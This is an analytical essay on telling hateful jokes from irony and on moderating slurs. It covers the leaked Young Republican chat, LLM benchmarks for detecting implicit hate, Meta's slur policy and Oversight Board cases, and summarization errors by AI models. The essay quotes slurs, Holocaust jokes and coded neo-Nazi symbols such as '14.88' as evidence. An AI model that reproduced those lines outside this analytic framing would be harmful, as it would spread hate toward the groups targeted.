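In October 2025 Politico published messages from a private Telegram chat among about a dozen leaders of Young Republican groups in New York, Kansas, Arizona and Vermont. The chat ran from January to mid-August 2025 and filled about 2,900 pages, according to Metro Weekly's *Leaked GOP Chats Include Anti-Gay Slurs, Holocaust 'Jokes'*.

In the best-known exchange, a member told Peter Giunta, then chair of the New York State group, that Michigan's Young Republicans would vote for "the most right wing person" to lead the national federation. According to The Independent, Giunta replied, "Great. I love Hitler." The chair of the Kansas group reacted with a smiley face. Democracy Now!'s *I Love Hitler* (2025) quotes Joe Maligno, the New York group's general counsel: "Can we fix the showers? Gas chambers don't fit the Hitler aesthetic." Members also called Black people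 monkeys and described rape as "epic".

Defenders said the messages were jokes. The podcaster Matt Walsh called "I love Hitler" clearly sarcastic and said Politico had taken many messages out of context. Tucker Carlson thought the men were showing off to one another. Fuentes called it "the language of Generation Z". Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, collected these responses in *Right-wing media downplay racist Republican group chat as just "jokes" by "kids"* and noted that the participants reportedly ranged in age from 24 to 35. Fuentes may be right about some of the messages, but he is a poor witness because he said five years earlier that irony is useful as cover.

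Kinnard (2025), in *JD Vance dismisses bipartisan outrage over racist and offensive Young Republican group chat*, reports that Vice President JD Vance called the messages "very offensive" and said that a stupid joke shouldn't ruin a young person's life. His defence was partly about what should happen to the people who wrote the messages, which is a separate question from whether the messages were hateful. Someone can accept his argument and still think the messages were hateful, or think they were harmless and still not want the people who wrote them running a political organization.

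Critics included many Republicans. The Young Republican National Federation called for those involved to resign, and Vermont's Republican governor called for the resignation of Samuel Douglass, a state senator. Emily Ngo, one of the two Politico reporters on the story, said in PBS News Hour's *Young Republicans' hateful group chat sparks condemnation* (2025) that she and her colleague had read all 2,900 pages of the chat to check whether the slurs were one-offs and whether anyone pushed back. They found a repeated pattern and no pushback.

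Jacobin's *Take the GOP's Nazi Group Chats Seriously* (2025) grants that people on the left also make crass jokes in private. But it points to an exchange about a Jewish colleague who may have miscounted convention delegates. Brianna Douglass, the senator's wife and an official of the national federation, wrote that her husband was giving the national organization too much credit by "expecting the Jew to be honest."

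Another reading falls between these two. UnHerd (2025) treats the chat as the work of edgelords, people who say extreme things to shock. Calder McHugh, a Politico Magazine reporter, said on WNYC's *The Young Republicans' Group Chat* that in some circles on the right such jokes are "the price of entry". Telling one shows the others that the speaker belongs. A person can be willing to tell such a joke without believing it.

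Walsh is probably right about "I love Hitler". Giunta had just heard that some delegates wanted the most right-wing candidate available, and he seems to have been offering an absurd qualification. That reading doesn't tell us much about the rest of the chat. Brianna Douglass's remark is hard to read as a joke, because she explained a possible mistake by saying that Jews are dishonest.

Calling a remark a joke also addresses only whether the speaker meant it literally, not whether he holds its targets in contempt. Maligno surely wasn't proposing to build gas chambers, but he could joke about that and still seriously hold Jews in contempt. Much of the argument over the chat made no progress because defenders were denying that the men wanted genocide while critics were accusing them of contempt.

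### Dog whistles and implicit hate

Hateful jokes are one form of implicit hate, which a reader has to infer because the words don't state it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts implicit hate by what the reader needs to recognize it. Sometimes the wording is enough, sometimes the reader has to work out which group a remark is about, and sometimes the remark makes sense only with missing context. The paper's system sends each type to a different detection method to avoid using intensive analysis on easy cases.

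A *dog whistle* is a phrase with a second meaning for insiders. When the Daily Stormer's administrator was recruiting writers, he offered $14.88 per article. To most people this is an odd price, but white supremacists would recognize 14 as a reference to a fourteen-word slogan and 88 as "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

That code is now too well known to hide much, but expressions that also have an ordinary use are harder to moderate. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes a common Muslim first name that people on extremist platforms also use as a contemptuous label for Muslims. A system that ignored the name would miss this abuse, but flagging every use would also flag mentions of men who have the name.

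Models can decode some of this language when prompted to look for it. In 2023, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. *IYKYK* (2025), a paper on extremist vocabulary (not the similarly titled one by Chance and colleagues), reports that the model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. This task is easier than moderation because the question reveals that there is a hidden meaning to find.

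Coded language is harder to detect without a hint. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports that even strong models often failed to detect it in Chinese customer reviews. The study wasn't about hate, so a tendency to avoid discussing hateful material probably didn't cause the failures. Coded language also changes over time, so any fixed test becomes less representative.

Antisemitism often relies on symbols and old conspiracy stories that a reader has to know. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B, on thousands of reports of antisemitic incidents. The models had trouble with historical context, symbols and antisemitism in everyday encounters. GPT-4o failed to recognize one incident as antisemitic from its description alone, but labelled it correctly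 once the prompt defined the types of harm.

Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as classic antisemitic tropes, while worked examples helped more with actions, such as assault. Definitions had mixed results for reclaimed slurs. This may be because a definition can supply a fact, such as what people have historically accused Jews of, but not a speaker's attitude.

### Harmful jokes in words and pictures

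Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, tested newer models on jokes. Seven annotators labelled 3,000 written jokes (2,000 in English and 1,000 in Arabic) as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. The models had to say whether each joke was harmful. The table gives the English results, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Implicitly harmful jokes caught | Explicitly harmful jokes caught | Safe jokes wrongly flagged |
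|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 57% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% | 96% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 47% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 missed few harmful jokes of either kind. Gemini 3 Pro missed far more but almost never flagged a safe joke, so the two models differ partly in how readily they flag jokes as harmful.

In Arabic, GPT-5.2 caught 72% of the implicitly harmful jokes and GPT-4o only 47%. ALLaM 7B, a model built for Arabic, caught 92%, but it did so by flagging most jokes, including about three-quarters of the safe ones.

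Memes were much harder to classify. GPT-5.2 detected 50% of the implicitly harmful English memes and Gemini 3 Pro about 10%, though Gemini detected 61% of the explicitly harmful ones. A moderator who relied on either model would miss many of the memes that extremists favour.

But the labels cover much more than hatred. The guideline counts a joke as harmful if it has a sexual, violent, racial or similar theme that could cause discomfort. A pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to "study hard" counts as explicitly harmful. A model that let it through would lose a point, even though most moderators wouldn't care about the mistake. The labels also don't record whether the teller meant the joke, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could distinguish a satirist from a bigot.

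### The ADL's AI Index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization founded to fight antisemitism, published an AI Index in January 2026. In *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), ADL says its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six companies' models between August and October 2025. They used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and AI systems assessed the answers.

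Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries gave arguments that Jews control the financial system, without any sign that the claim is harmful.

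The Index measures both whether a model recognizes hateful material and how it responds. In one test, researchers asked models to summarize an article denying the Holocaust and to write talking points supporting it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. A model that wrote the talking points would score low whether or not it recognized the article as Holocaust denial. Low scores are therefore a good reason to worry about what these models will write, but weaker evidence about what they can detect.

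The ADL also decided what counted as bias. One of the Index's three main content areas, "anti-Zionist," covers hostility to Zionists and Zionism, and people disagree about when that is antisemitic. Halevy and colleagues instead left out incidents whose only labels concerned Israel and kept types that two competing definitions of antisemitism both cover. The Index's overall scores are more informative to readers who accept the ADL's view.

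Neither choice helps much with deniable jokes. The examples the ADL describes are mostly hateful claims stated as fact, and a model that rebuts "Jews control the banks" every time may still fail to interpret Maligno's remark about the showers.

### Evidence that can separate a joke from a conviction

When a message is ambiguous, its context may make it clearer, including who the target is and whether they are present. People who banter insult someone who can answer. The Young Republicans used slurs about political opponents, including rivals in their own party, who couldn't see the chat to object or join in. But Tom was also absent when Al used the f-word about him, and Al meant no contempt. The target's absence therefore removes one sign of friendly play but doesn't prove that the speaker is hostile.

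Repetition is harder to excuse than a single remark, which is why Ngo and her colleague read the whole chat. Somebody who makes one gas-chamber joke may regret it an hour later, but somebody who makes them for seven months evidently enjoys them. Still, a comedian who plays a bigot may repeat the same lines every night for years. Repetition supports reading the jokes as satire if the bigot looks foolish each time, but not if Jews or Black people do.

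A person's sincere statements elsewhere are usually the best evidence of whether their jokes cover hatred. Fuentes's 2020 video and Anglin's style guide are strong evidence because both men were explaining their jokes to people they expected to agree with them. The date of a statement also matters, because a man who has left a neo-Nazi group and now parodies it may have ten years of sincere hatred in his old posts. A lack of hateful statements elsewhere doesn't rule out hatred. Kinnard reports that the Young Republicans worried openly about leaks, so they presumably took more care in public.

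A call to act can make a joke dangerous whatever the speaker believes. Fuentes was answering a man who had asked what to do to his wife and could have followed the advice that evening. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* also calls for action throughout, but it is satire, and no reader was likely to start selling babies for food. So it matters whether a listener could carry out the suggestion and whether the speaker had reason to think someone might. A speaker can also be sincere without calling for anything. According to HuffPost, the Daily Stormer took some care not to endorse violence openly while working to enrage its readers.

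Replies show how listeners took the message. People who answer a joke about deporting a neighbour with a sillier joke may be playing, but people who answer with the neighbour's address are not. The smiley face under "I love Hitler" is ambiguous. If such jokes are loyalty tests, as McHugh suggests, a member who disliked them might still have added a smiley to stay accepted by the group. A satirist can also attract real bigots who miss the satire, so replies are better evidence about the audience than about the speaker.

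Politico's reporters had seven months of messages. A model given messages from a single afternoon would have only a couple of bad jokes as evidence, so it would be a guess to conclude either that the messages were jokes or that the people who wrote them are Nazis.

### Harm to the people who hear the joke

Knowing for certain that a speaker was joking doesn't show that the joke was harmless. In 2020 Oona Flood, a Japanese American student at the University of California, Los Angeles, grew worried about a classmate, Christian Secor, who said he loved guns, posted racist and antisemitic memes and supported Fuentes. When another student complained about a tweet, Secor said that it was "post irony" and that people who saw more than a joke in it were giving themselves away. Flood told NPR, in a report WBEZ carried, that they felt threatened but also feared sounding like a "snowflake".

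Federal prosecutors later charged Secor with taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He had pleaded not guilty when NPR reported the case. The charge doesn't prove that his tweets were sincere. But in 2020 Flood had to decide whether to feel safe near him, with no way of knowing whether he meant the tweets. Flood would have been just as frightened if he had been joking.

Jokes can also affect people who aren't their targets. Sharshar and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Thomas Ford and others, which found that humour about sensitive subjects can relax norms against prejudice and make people more tolerant of discrimination. The speaker doesn't have to believe the joke for this to happen. If everyone laughs at a joke about Jews being dishonest, a newcomer learns that nobody in the group will object to treating Jews as dishonest.

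A speaker's intent still matters for blame. Someone who repeats a vile joke to impress friends has done something less bad than someone recruiting for a neo-Nazi movement, and an employer might reasonably treat them differently. But leaders in the Young Republicans' chat also discussed who should run their organization's chapters. A Jewish member who wanted one of those posts would have depended on people who talked this way about Jews, and would have had good reason to expect unfair treatment whether or not those people were joking.

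## How moderation systems turn a reading into a removal

A moderation system has to act on its reading of a post even when that reading is uncertain. Suppose Al posts his line about Tom on Instagram. In a typical system, software estimates how likely the line is to break the platform's written rules. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer, and Al can appeal if the post is removed. At any of these steps, the software or a reviewer can miss that Al is gay and is mocking homophobes.

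### Meta's rule on slurs

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans "content that describes or negatively targets people with slurs". People may repeat a slur to condemn or report on it, or use one "self-referentially or in an empowering way". Both exceptions apply only if the speaker's intention is clear, and Meta "may remove content" if it isn't. A separate exception covers satirical posts that attribute the hateful part to someone else in order to mock or criticize it.

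Because the ban covers describing people with a slur as well as attacking them, a gay man who proudly calls himself the f-word breaks the rule unless the exception applies to him. Al's line is a harder case because he is describing Tom, not himself, and a reviewer who knows neither of them can't be sure why. Under this rule, the reviewer could remove the line even if they thought Al was probably joking.

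### Scores and thresholds

For most of the past decade, a classifier trained on labelled posts usually made the first estimate. Perspective API was the best known. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including *The New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, will shut it down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

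Perspective received a short text and returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It had no information about who was speaking to whom, so Al's message and the straight manager's would have received the same score. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. A long post that quoted a slur at the start and condemned it at the end could have been scored without the condemnation.

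The operator then has to choose a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, *H* the harm of leaving a hateful post up and *W* the harm of removing a harmless one. Removal does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *H*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If removing a harmless post is three times as bad, it rises to 0.75.

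This works only if the score is a real probability, and Perspective's wasn't. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to fit a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity there, it would mean only about 17% on a forum where one post in twenty is toxic. Researchers who used Perspective often picked a threshold for each study without reporting it.

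The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on the old version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. An operator who kept the same threshold could have enforced a different standard without knowing it.

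### Putting the policy in the prompt

A traditional classifier learns a policy only from posts that people have labelled under it, so an operator who wants to permit reclaimed slurs has to relabel examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely available models that take a written policy together with a post and return a decision with their reasoning, so the operator can change the rule by editing the policy.

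The operator can also supply information about the author. In an example from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a prompt that also includes examples of posts that do and don't break the policy. For Al's line, his recent posts would probably help more than his biography, since most of the systems in MultiPRIDE did worse when given biographies.

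OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on every post. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model reviews. An operator who handled hate speech this way would need a first classifier that rarely misses it. If that classifier reacted mainly to slurs, a hateful joke without one might never reach the model that reads the policy.

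*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a policy the prompt should include. Two of the researchers independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third checked the posts on which they disagreed. With only short definitions of each type of harm, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%.

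Many flags were still wrong, partly because only 2.7% of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were unsafe. Given the full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts, but 45% of its flags were mistakes. GPT-5.6 caught 58%, and 69% of its flags were mistakes. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags on these posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The test covered everything from pornography to threats, so its results are weak evidence about slurs in particular.

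Writing an exception into the policy doesn't ensure that a model will apply it. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had the same full policy, but when Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The exemption that Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma also failed for the n-word.

*Case as Judge* (2026) notes that a minor edit to a policy's wording may also change the decision on the same post. Its own system instead stores past cases, compares each new post with them, and decides by a vote among all the cases that are similar enough. An operator changes the policy by relabelling cases. This design should make decisions steadier, but Al's line and the straight manager's would match the same cases if the system compared only their words.

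The company that built a model can add instructions that take priority over the operator's, as Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. An exemption for reclaimed slurs could therefore conflict with an instruction that the operator has never read.

### How much the choice of system matters

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same 1.3 million English sentences. The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a stock phrase, and some sentences also called for excluding or harming the group. About 960,000 sentences were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral.

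On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, though some of that gap may reflect different scales. The disagreement is clearer on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was racial, and especially when it targeted Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags a text at about 0.40, so it would have flagged none of them.

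Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as hidden hate speech. That is reasonable if an outsider wrote them, since the slur then expresses contempt whatever follows it. But a Black writer could use the same words affectionately. Because the sentences have no real writer or audience, the test can show that Claude and OpenAI's service disagree but not which is right.

The researchers left out any definition of hate speech to see what each system would do by default, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as hateful. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models one detailed policy, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 agreed fairly well even on the hardest set of posts, scoring 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance. The two tests used different models and posts, but together they suggest that an operator who relies on a system's default standard is letting the company that built it decide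 what counts as hateful.

Users usually can't find out which standard applies to them. Fasching says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use, though he thinks they are highly likely to be using or considering systems like these.

### A poem in eight images

Human reviewers can make the same mistakes as software if they receive as little context. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a single post with eight images to swipe through. The poem criticized President Javier Milei's government and people who wouldn't protest against it. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't a gay man, a trans woman, a woman, a retiree or a student, and it used slurs for the first two.

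The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, can order the company to restore a post and make recommendations that Meta may decline. The Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes how Meta removed part of a poem posted as eight images. No user had reported the poem, but a day later Meta's software flagged the second image and sent it to a reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven. The reviewer removed the image and put a strike on the user's account. A second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the image only after the Board selected the case and the company's policy experts read the whole poem.

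The software missed the fourth image, which contained one of the same slurs. The Board found it "virtually impossible" for reviewers to tell from one image that the poem was using the slurs permissibly. Removing part of a poem can change its meaning, especially if readers don't know that anything is missing.

Meta might have removed the post even with the full poem. It generally doesn't let ordinary reviewers infer a speaker's intent, because it thinks "divining intent" leads to biased and inconsistent decisions. Reviewers may consider intent only if it is plain from the post, and Meta's example was a post that says "I denounce the use of" the slur. The Board answered that people rarely express themselves so formulaically. Meta has a point about consistency, since two reviewers can easily guess differently. But a rule that depends on clear intent can't work well if reviewers may recognize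 that intent only in a set phrase.

The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* concerns a carousel of nine images that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025 about older lesbian couples, whom people usually describe as very close friends. Two of the images contained a slur for lesbians that the user was reclaiming, but Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

### Five posts restored in June 2026

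The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed and later restored:

- In Greece, a user shared a podcast clip in which a drag performer described themselves with the Greek equivalent of the f-word.
- In Germany, a user filmed themselves walking through Berlin and joked in Turkish about shocking other Turks there, using a Turkish equivalent of the f-word for themselves.
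- In Ecuador, a user greeted a friend as "my cholo", using an old insult for poorer Indigenous and mixed-race people that many now use with affection.
- In the United States, a user posted a rap battle in which a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's lines, replacing the n-word with a slur for white people.
- In India, a user told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed.

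Only the American post was in English. The Indian case is perhaps the simplest mistake, because nobody could tell that man's story without using his name. The American case is the hardest to describe as reclamation in the usual sense. Meta justified restoring the post by pointing to first-person phrases such as "one of my", although the white rapper was mainly answering another performer's lyrics.

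The Board doesn't say whether software or people first flagged these five posts, so we can't tell how much AI contributed to the mistaken removals. In *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta acknowledges that it removed all five in error and says there will be no further updates on the case.

For years, the Board has recommended changes that might prevent such mistakes. Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) gives the company's response on carousels, and the Board's decisions describe progress on its other recommendations.

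| Recommendation | What Meta has done |
|---|---|
| Let users say in an appeal that an exception applies | Added a way to give context; the Board doesn't know in which countries and languages |
| Give those appeals priority for human review | Still assessing whether this is feasible |
| Check accuracy on the exceptions, including self-referential use | Carried out an assessment and gave the Board precision figures for its hate-speech policy |
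| Publish accuracy results that people can compare across languages | Launched a new measurement system but had shared no data by June 2026 |
| Show reviewers every image in a carousel | In November 2025, was assessing feasibility and warned of longer reviews and backlogs |
| Test moderation tools before and after introducing a new type of post | Says it already does this; the Board hasn't received the details |

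As of May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress, some since 2023. Meta's concern about backlogs is reasonable, because reviewers can judge many images without seeing the rest of a carousel. But Meta could show them the whole post only when an image contains a slur that people often reclaim, and it has said it may limit the change to certain kinds of review.

### Why appeals can't supply an error rate

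These cases can't show how often Meta gets reclaimed slurs wrong. The Board publishes a summary decision, such as the June 2026 one, only when Meta has already admitted its mistake, so every summary decision involves an error. The Board also chooses its cases from all the appeals it receives, which Boicel put at more than a million by 2024, and many people who lose a post never appeal.

Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of removed posts, checked by people who understand the language and the community. To measure under-flagging, Meta would also need a random sample of the posts it left up.

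A company also needs to know how common reclaimed use is, because precision varies with the mix of posts. Suppose a system removes 80% of derogatory posts and wrongly removes 20% of reclaimed ones. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 posts that each contain a slur, assuming each is either derogatory or reclaimed.

| Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts removed | Reclaimed posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
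|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (9%) | 728 | 18 | 2% |
| 590 (59%) | 328 | 118 | 26% |
| 900 (90%) | 80 | 180 | 69% |

The first two shares come from the English MultiPRIDE posts and from Chance and Chang's test set. Neither share is an estimate for a real platform, and many of MultiPRIDE's other posts were neutral rather than derogatory. The last row is closer to a forum where most uses of a slur are friendly.

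The system performs equally well in all three rows. A company with the first mix of posts could truthfully report that 98% of its removals were correct while deleting one in five posts in which people used a slur for themselves or their friends. Publishing accuracy by language, as the Board wants, wouldn't reveal this unless Meta also counted reclaimed posts separately.

### The case for exempting reclaimed use

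The people who lose posts for using reclaimed slurs usually belong to the groups that a ban on slurs is meant to protect. A gay user who proudly writes the f-slur may repeatedly lose posts to false alarms that don't affect a straight user who never writes it. A Black user may also face a classifier's dialect bias.

These losses can be serious. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, Meta removed a video whose caption used a form of the f-word to describe the performer who posted it. The performer said such posts help them get bookings. The Argentine poem called for protest a few days before a march, when even a short delay could have mattered. In an earlier case about Arabic slurs, three moderators wrongly judged a post to be hate speech. According to the Oversight Board, Meta restored the post, then removed it again after another user reported it.

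An exemption also lets people discuss how others treat them. The Brazilian user was describing how social pressure and the fear of being institutionalized had pushed older lesbians to hide their relationships. Without a word that people use against lesbians, she could still have told the story, but less fully and in somebody else's terms.

### The case against an exemption

An outsider can pretend to belong to the group, for example by writing "as a gay man" before a homophobic slur. Meta's exception depends on intention rather than proof of identity, which protects people's privacy but makes the pretence easier. Threats and insults aimed at other people would still look hostile, but an impostor could use the exception to fill a page with slurs that appear to be self-description.

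Members of the same group can also use a slur for different reasons. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)* distinguishes three: regaining control, being funny and strengthening relationships in the community. Meta's exception for slurs used "in an empowering way" fits the first best. Meta restored "my cholo", a friendly greeting, by interpreting the exception to include positive uses in general. If an exception also covered humour, people who disguise contempt as a joke could exploit it.

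Other people also may not see these words as empowering. In *The use and perception of reclaimed group labels for lesbian women*, participants considered reclaimed labels more offensive than plain descriptive ones. They saw gay men who used a derogatory label as having less agency, but the choice of label did not affect how much power they thought lesbian women had. Some members of a group may object too. Boicel recalls that many Asian American organizations still opposed the Slants' name after the Asian American band won the right to register it as a trademark.

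In its decision on the Arabic slurs (reproduced in CYRILLA, a collection of digital-rights law), the Board accepts that slurs can intimidate or upset users who come across them when nothing shows that the writer meant no offence. Clear context makes this harm less likely but may not remove it.

### Three experiments on overhearing reclaimed slurs

*Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), by Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska at the University of Warsaw, reports three studies that provide the best experimental evidence against an exemption. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*. In the first study, 489 heterosexual Polish adults believed they were evaluating software that makes speech clearer in noisy places. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur,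 which the researchers said came from either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering.

Everyone then heard new recordings of ordinary homophobic abuse and rated how offensive it was. Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur from the "pride parade" rated the abuse less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. They also expressed less acceptance of gay people, for example as neighbours. The researchers found no significant desensitization among liberals. A second study with 242 heterosexual conservatives produced the same pattern.

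The third study tested 181 gay people. The slur worsened their mood about as much when it came from the supposed pride parade as when they heard it as ordinary abuse. Hearing the pride parade version also didn't protect them from the effects of abuse they heard later. Software that analysed their facial expressions found similar levels of negative emotion for both versions. Neither version increased their internalized homophobia or reduced their sense of power.

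These results give good reason to doubt that a friendly setting makes a slur harmless to everyone who hears it. They are weaker evidence about most reclaimed speech, because the main sign of reclamation was a statement about where the recording came from, and participants were overhearing strangers, without the shared history that lets Bob understand Al. A gay man who dislikes hearing the f-word from a stranger at a parade may enjoy hearing it from a friend.

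The researchers also measured reactions within a single session, so the studies can't show whether people stay desensitized. All participants were in Poland, where hostility to gay people is common in public life, and all slurs were homophobic. The results might differ in another country or for the n-word.

The experiments also didn't test moderation. They show that overhearing a slur can have negative effects even when the speaker means no harm, and the same could be true of reading a news report that quotes one. A platform that removed reclaimed slurs for this reason should, to be consistent, consider removing such reports too, which few people would want. The evidence better supports limiting how often strangers come across posts containing reclaimed slurs than banning people from writing them to one another.

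### Responses short of removal

The Oversight Board applies international human-rights law to Meta, under which a restriction on speech must be the "least intrusive instrument" that could protect people. Removal often fails that test when a post's meaning is uncertain.

| Response | If the post was harmless | If the post was hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The author loses it and may get a strike | Other people can no longer see it |
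| Warning label | People can still read it, but the label may accuse the author | People who ignore the warning still see it |
| Reduced reach | Fewer strangers see it, and the author may not know why | Followers still see it |
| Rules set by the community | Moderators who know the author can leave it up | A group that shares the hatred can leave it up too |

The formula for choosing a threshold shows when a milder response, such as a label, makes sense. Suppose again that wrongly removing a post is three times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, that a label prevents half the harm of a hateful post, and that a mistaken label does a tenth as much damage as a mistaken removal. On these invented figures, a label is the best choice when the probability that a post is hateful is between about 0.38 and 0.84, and removal is best above that. Without labels, the operator would remove posts from 0.75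 upwards.

The wording of the label matters. "Contains a slur" is true of Al's line whatever he meant by it, but applying "intolerance", one of Bluesky's labels, would accuse him of something he didn't do. Labels can also be wrong or missing. Majumdar and colleagues judged 16% of a sample of labeled Bluesky posts to be safe, and 35% of a set of similar unlabeled posts to be unsafe.

A platform could reduce the reach of posts with reclaimed slurs by not recommending them to people who don't follow the author, which would make strangers less likely to come across them. But it should tell the author. A drag performer whose videos stop reaching new people could lose bookings, just as if the videos had been removed, and without notice would have no decision to appeal.

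A community can also decide which words its members may use. A forum for gay men might allow the f-word between regulars and forbid it towards anyone who objects. Its moderators would often know who was joking. Neumann and colleagues warn that the advantage of knowing the community could fade if volunteers hand enforcement to a language model, because the volunteers would lose practice at judging cases and might rewrite their rules to suit what the model can follow. They recommend using models only to assist or supplement human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a removal.

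Community rules need limits from outside, since the Young Republicans' chat was also a community with its own norms. A platform could let groups decide whether members may use slurs for themselves and each other, but still ban members from using them against anyone else.

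## How an assistant should summarize and describe such conversations

If a platform removes Al's message about Tom, Al can appeal. But if an assistant summarizes the chat for the personnel department and reports that Al abused a colleague, Al may never learn that the summary exists. If the summary instead makes real abuse of Tom look harmless, Tom may not learn of it either.

An assistant summarizing a conversation selects messages, attributes statements to people, rewords them and characterizes the conversation as a whole. Each step can make a hostile conversation look harmless or a friendly one look hateful.

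| Step | How it can smear friends | How it can launder hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Including an insult but not the laughing reply | Including the plans for Friday but not the request to stop |
| Attributing | Crediting Al with a slur that he was quoting | Reporting "Tom makes people uncomfortable" as a fact, not as one man's claim |
| Rewording | Turning "you absolute idiot" into "she attacked his intelligence" | Turning a slur into "strong language" |
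| Characterizing | Calling a roast "harassment" | Calling harassment "banter" |

### Leaving messages out

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. In 29.7% of the summaries, the model had skipped at least one message completely, most often one from the middle of the conversation. The annotators counted every skipped message except greetings, so many of the missing messages probably didn't matter. But in a chat among friends, the missing message could be the one in which somebody asks the others to stop. These conversations had only 4 to 20 messages, and a model that summarizes a year of group chat has to skip nearly everything.

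Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found a milder version of the problem. They tested four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on product reviews and news interviews. About 6% of the summaries were clearly more similar to the first third of the source than to the middle third. If friends start by joking and end up in a quarrel, a summary that favours the opening understates the quarrel. One remedy they tested was to summarize each third separately and give each about the same space. This should keep the middle from being neglected, but it could separate an insult from its reply if the two fall in different thirds.

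OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, warns that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The model then receives only part of it, and the user may not know which part the system cut. A summary of a long chat should therefore state which dates or messages it covers.

### Who said it

In 20.8% of the summaries that Ramnath and colleagues checked, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact. For example, if a chatbot says it is looking up a recipe, the summary might report that it looked one up, even though the conversation doesn't show whether it did. The researchers consider this acceptable when little is at stake.

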